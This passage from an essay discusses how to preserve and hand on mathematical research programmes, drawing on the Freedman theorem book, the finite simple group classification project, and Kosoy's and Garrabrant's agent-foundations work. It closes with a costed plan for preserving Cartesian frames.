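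The second attempt began in 2013, when Freedman gave new lectures by video over a semester to 50 young mathematicians who were new to the subject. Stefan Behrens led the effort to turn the lectures into notes, and in 2016 Mark Powell and others lectured from the notes and began filling in more details. Powell, Behrens and three other editors then organised a book with 20 contributors. The book gives a short summary of the proof, then a longer one, then all the details, so that readers can see where an argument is going before they follow it.

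Learning the proof well enough to explain it also helped people extend it. Several contributors have published new research based on Freedman's ideas, including a paper on new applications of techniques that had gone unused. But the book took eight years from the first lecture, even with Freedman alive and eager to help.

The other rescue began before the experts had gone. In 1981 the proof of the classification was spread across hundreds of articles, some of which cited unpublished articles. Lyons and Daniel Gorenstein decided to write out the whole proof in a series of volumes, assuming only a short list of results. Solomon describes in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018) how they recruited him in 1982, then brought in Richard Foote and Gernot Stroth to write particular parts.

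Gorenstein died in 1992, before any of the volumes appeared. Lyons and Solomon carried on and published six by 2005. The seventh appeared in 2018, and they hoped to finish all twelve by 2023. In March of that year, *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023) reported that eight had been published and a ninth submitted.

The project survived Gorenstein's death partly because he had worked on it with two other people for ten years. They also had a written strategy, set out in the first volume, which Solomon said had remained largely unchanged. Newer people joined too, including Inna Capdeboscq, who co-wrote the ninth volume.

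Axiom's 24 days of computing didn't finish this project. Its Lean version follows the original proof, and Cureton and colleagues provide a map for exploring how the parts fit together. A mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true would still be better off with a book written for people.

### Open problems

A good list of open problems lets a newcomer start without first finding a question. The third part of the book on Freedman's theorem covers major unsolved problems that readers could attempt once they knew the proof. Garrabrant's list for factored sets worked best where he had stated a problem exactly.

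Solomon's 2018 article is a good model for a large project. In it, Solomon names the three remaining cases, explains who has drafted what, and identifies the case most likely to delay the whole series. He also states a result that would help if anybody could prove it. The result follows easily from the classification, but he warns that this argument would be circular, because the classification is what the project is trying to prove. Without that warning, a newcomer might spend weeks on this shortcut.

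Researchers can also write open problems in a formal language such as Lean. DeepMind keeps a collection called Formal Conjectures, and AI systems can attempt any problem stated this way. The work required to state a problem varies a great deal. A proposed entry for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of code just to state the conjecture, because Lean's main library lacked the necessary definitions.

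Formal statements don't help with problems that nobody knows how to state. Someone could write "prove the fundamental theorem for symmetric factored sets" in Lean after choosing rules for swapping factors, but "find a good definition of an agent" can't be written that way. Lists of open problems also go out of date, so each entry needs a date and the name of anyone known to be working on it. Each entry also needs a note of what would count as a solution.

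### The purpose and the rejected alternatives

Published papers seldom record what a definition is for or which versions came before it, because authors usually present the one that worked.

The classification project has a good example of a recorded reason. The original proof divided simple groups into "even" and "odd" types by testing certain subgroups. If any of these subgroups failed the test, however small it was, the group counted as odd, which left many more odd groups to deal with. Solomon explains this weakness and gives a better definition that tests only subgroups that are large in a particular sense. He adds that the new volumes use yet another definition, which is complicated but suits their approach. Without this explanation, a successor might go back to the original definition because it looks simpler.

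Cartesian frames have a partial record of this kind. In his post "Eight Definitions of Observability", Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of what it means for an agent to be able to observe something. They help a reader understand the idea in several ways, but they don't show which other ideas he tried and dropped.

韩 reports that the Tsinghua team's software breaks a large goal into smaller results and records failed approaches so that it won't repeat them. Recording failures is easier for proofs than for definitions, because the checker can detect a failed proof, but a person has to write down why a definition seemed wrong.

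A record for Garrabrant's definition of a subagent in factored sets might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| **What should it capture?** | A member who affects the world only through the team |
| **Which example must it get right?** | A committee member whose vote matters only through the result |
| **What is the current definition?** | $C \perp W \mid D$ |
| **What is wrong with it?** | It also makes the world a subagent of the team |
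| **Which repair did he decline?** | Restricting what counts as an agent, because he wanted to avoid deciding that |
| **What is missing?** | An agent after it makes a commitment |

Garrabrant has said all this in public, but in several places. He answered Filan's questions readily, so an interviewer could probably fill in similar tables for the other main definitions in a few conversations.

The record can't contain reasons that the architect has forgotten or never put into words. A reason written down years later may be tidier than the real one. An architect who drops a definition should therefore write down why at the time, even if the note is only two sentences and a counterexample.

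### Training someone to take over

Vanessa Kosoy has tried several ways to pass on her learning-theoretic programme. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* explains its goals to beginners, and Brittany Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism teaches them some of the mathematics. Kosoy has also mentored at MATS, whose *Agent Foundations* page offered projects on her programme. *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* asks for donations to support researchers working in the same area.

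Kosoy's closest collaborator is Alex Appel, who helped her develop infra-Bayesianism. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application, lists the two of them as the whole team of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). They were studying how learners exploit the way the world is built from simpler parts, agents that reason about their own thinking, and groups of agents that have to predict one another.

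Appel is the best evidence that someone else can share Kosoy's judgement, because Appel helped create infra-Bayesianism, which meant choosing definitions as well as proving theorems. But Appel has always worked alongside Kosoy, so nobody knows whether the programme would keep its direction without Kosoy. Public sources also don't show clearly how many of the people Kosoy mentored have stayed with the programme. A short mentoring project can produce a useful paper or explanation without preparing anyone to lead the programme.

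Kosoy applied for money to hire a third researcher for about a year. She planned to find someone suitable, train them and write papers with them. She warned that she might not find anyone, that the person she hired might not be good enough, or that the chosen research direction might fail. By March 2026 the application had closed without raising any money.

CORAL did have other funding. Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the year before the application, from five sources:

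- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, chosen at random, decides where it goes
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Five funding sources protect the group better than a single employer protected MIRI's team. But MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their money to Kosoy personally, and Appel couldn't count on keeping that part if Kosoy left. The funders were willing to support the people already doing the research, but the bid to train another researcher failed.

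Training a successor is slow even when it succeeds. Solomon had worked with Gorenstein for ten years by the time Gorenstein died. An architect who starts training a successor only when they want to leave has probably started too late. The architect can find out earlier whether a successor is ready by letting them choose the next definition and hearing their reasons before giving an opinion.

### A plan for Cartesian frames

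Cartesian frames would be a good framework to preserve first. The theory is small, Kumar has already formalised it, and its account of subagents is still better developed than its replacement's. The table gives a possible plan. Its time estimates are rough, in months of full-time work, and don't come from any project that has done this.

| Item | People | Months (estimate) | Job it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
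| An archive of the posts, comments, papers and HOL scripts, with the software needed to run them | An engineer | 0.5 | Checking |
| An updated formal version, with every statement compared with the posts | A mathematician using an AI system | 1.5 | Checking |
| A guide with worked examples and exercises, revised after several newcomers have tried it | A writer and a mathematician | 4 | Teaching |
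| A dated list of open problems, stated exactly where possible | A mathematician | 1 | Extending |
| A record of what each main definition is for and what Garrabrant rejected | An interviewer (1 month) and Garrabrant (0.5) | 1.5 | Changing definitions |
| A year of joint work on the missing theory of subagents | A successor (12 months) and Garrabrant (1) | 13 | Extending and changing definitions |
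| **Total** | | **21.5** | |

Comparing statements would take up most of the time for the formal version, because the AI system could write the proofs in days. The guide should take much less time than the book on Freedman's theorem, since the mathematics is far easier. Garrabrant's month in the last row is about three hours a week for a year, similar to the few hours a week that Wentworth gives Duleba.

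If CORAL's $400,000 mainly supported its two members, a year of one person's work costs about $200,000. At that rate the whole plan would cost about $360,000, or about $140,000 without the year of joint work. These figures could easily be wrong by half, because salaries and overheads vary widely.

The last two items depend on Garrabrant. If he didn't want to take part, an interviewer could talk to Kumar and to Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, who wrote the philosophers' version with him. They could probably explain how the definitions work, but might not know why he chose them. A successor could still use the posts and the interview with Filan to work on subagents, though they would have to make many of the decisions again.

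If there is only enough money for part of the plan, the record of definitions is the best place to start. It costs about $25,000 at the same rate, and it becomes harder to make as Garrabrant forgets details. The formal proofs can wait longer, since Kumar's version exists and AI is making such work cheaper every year.
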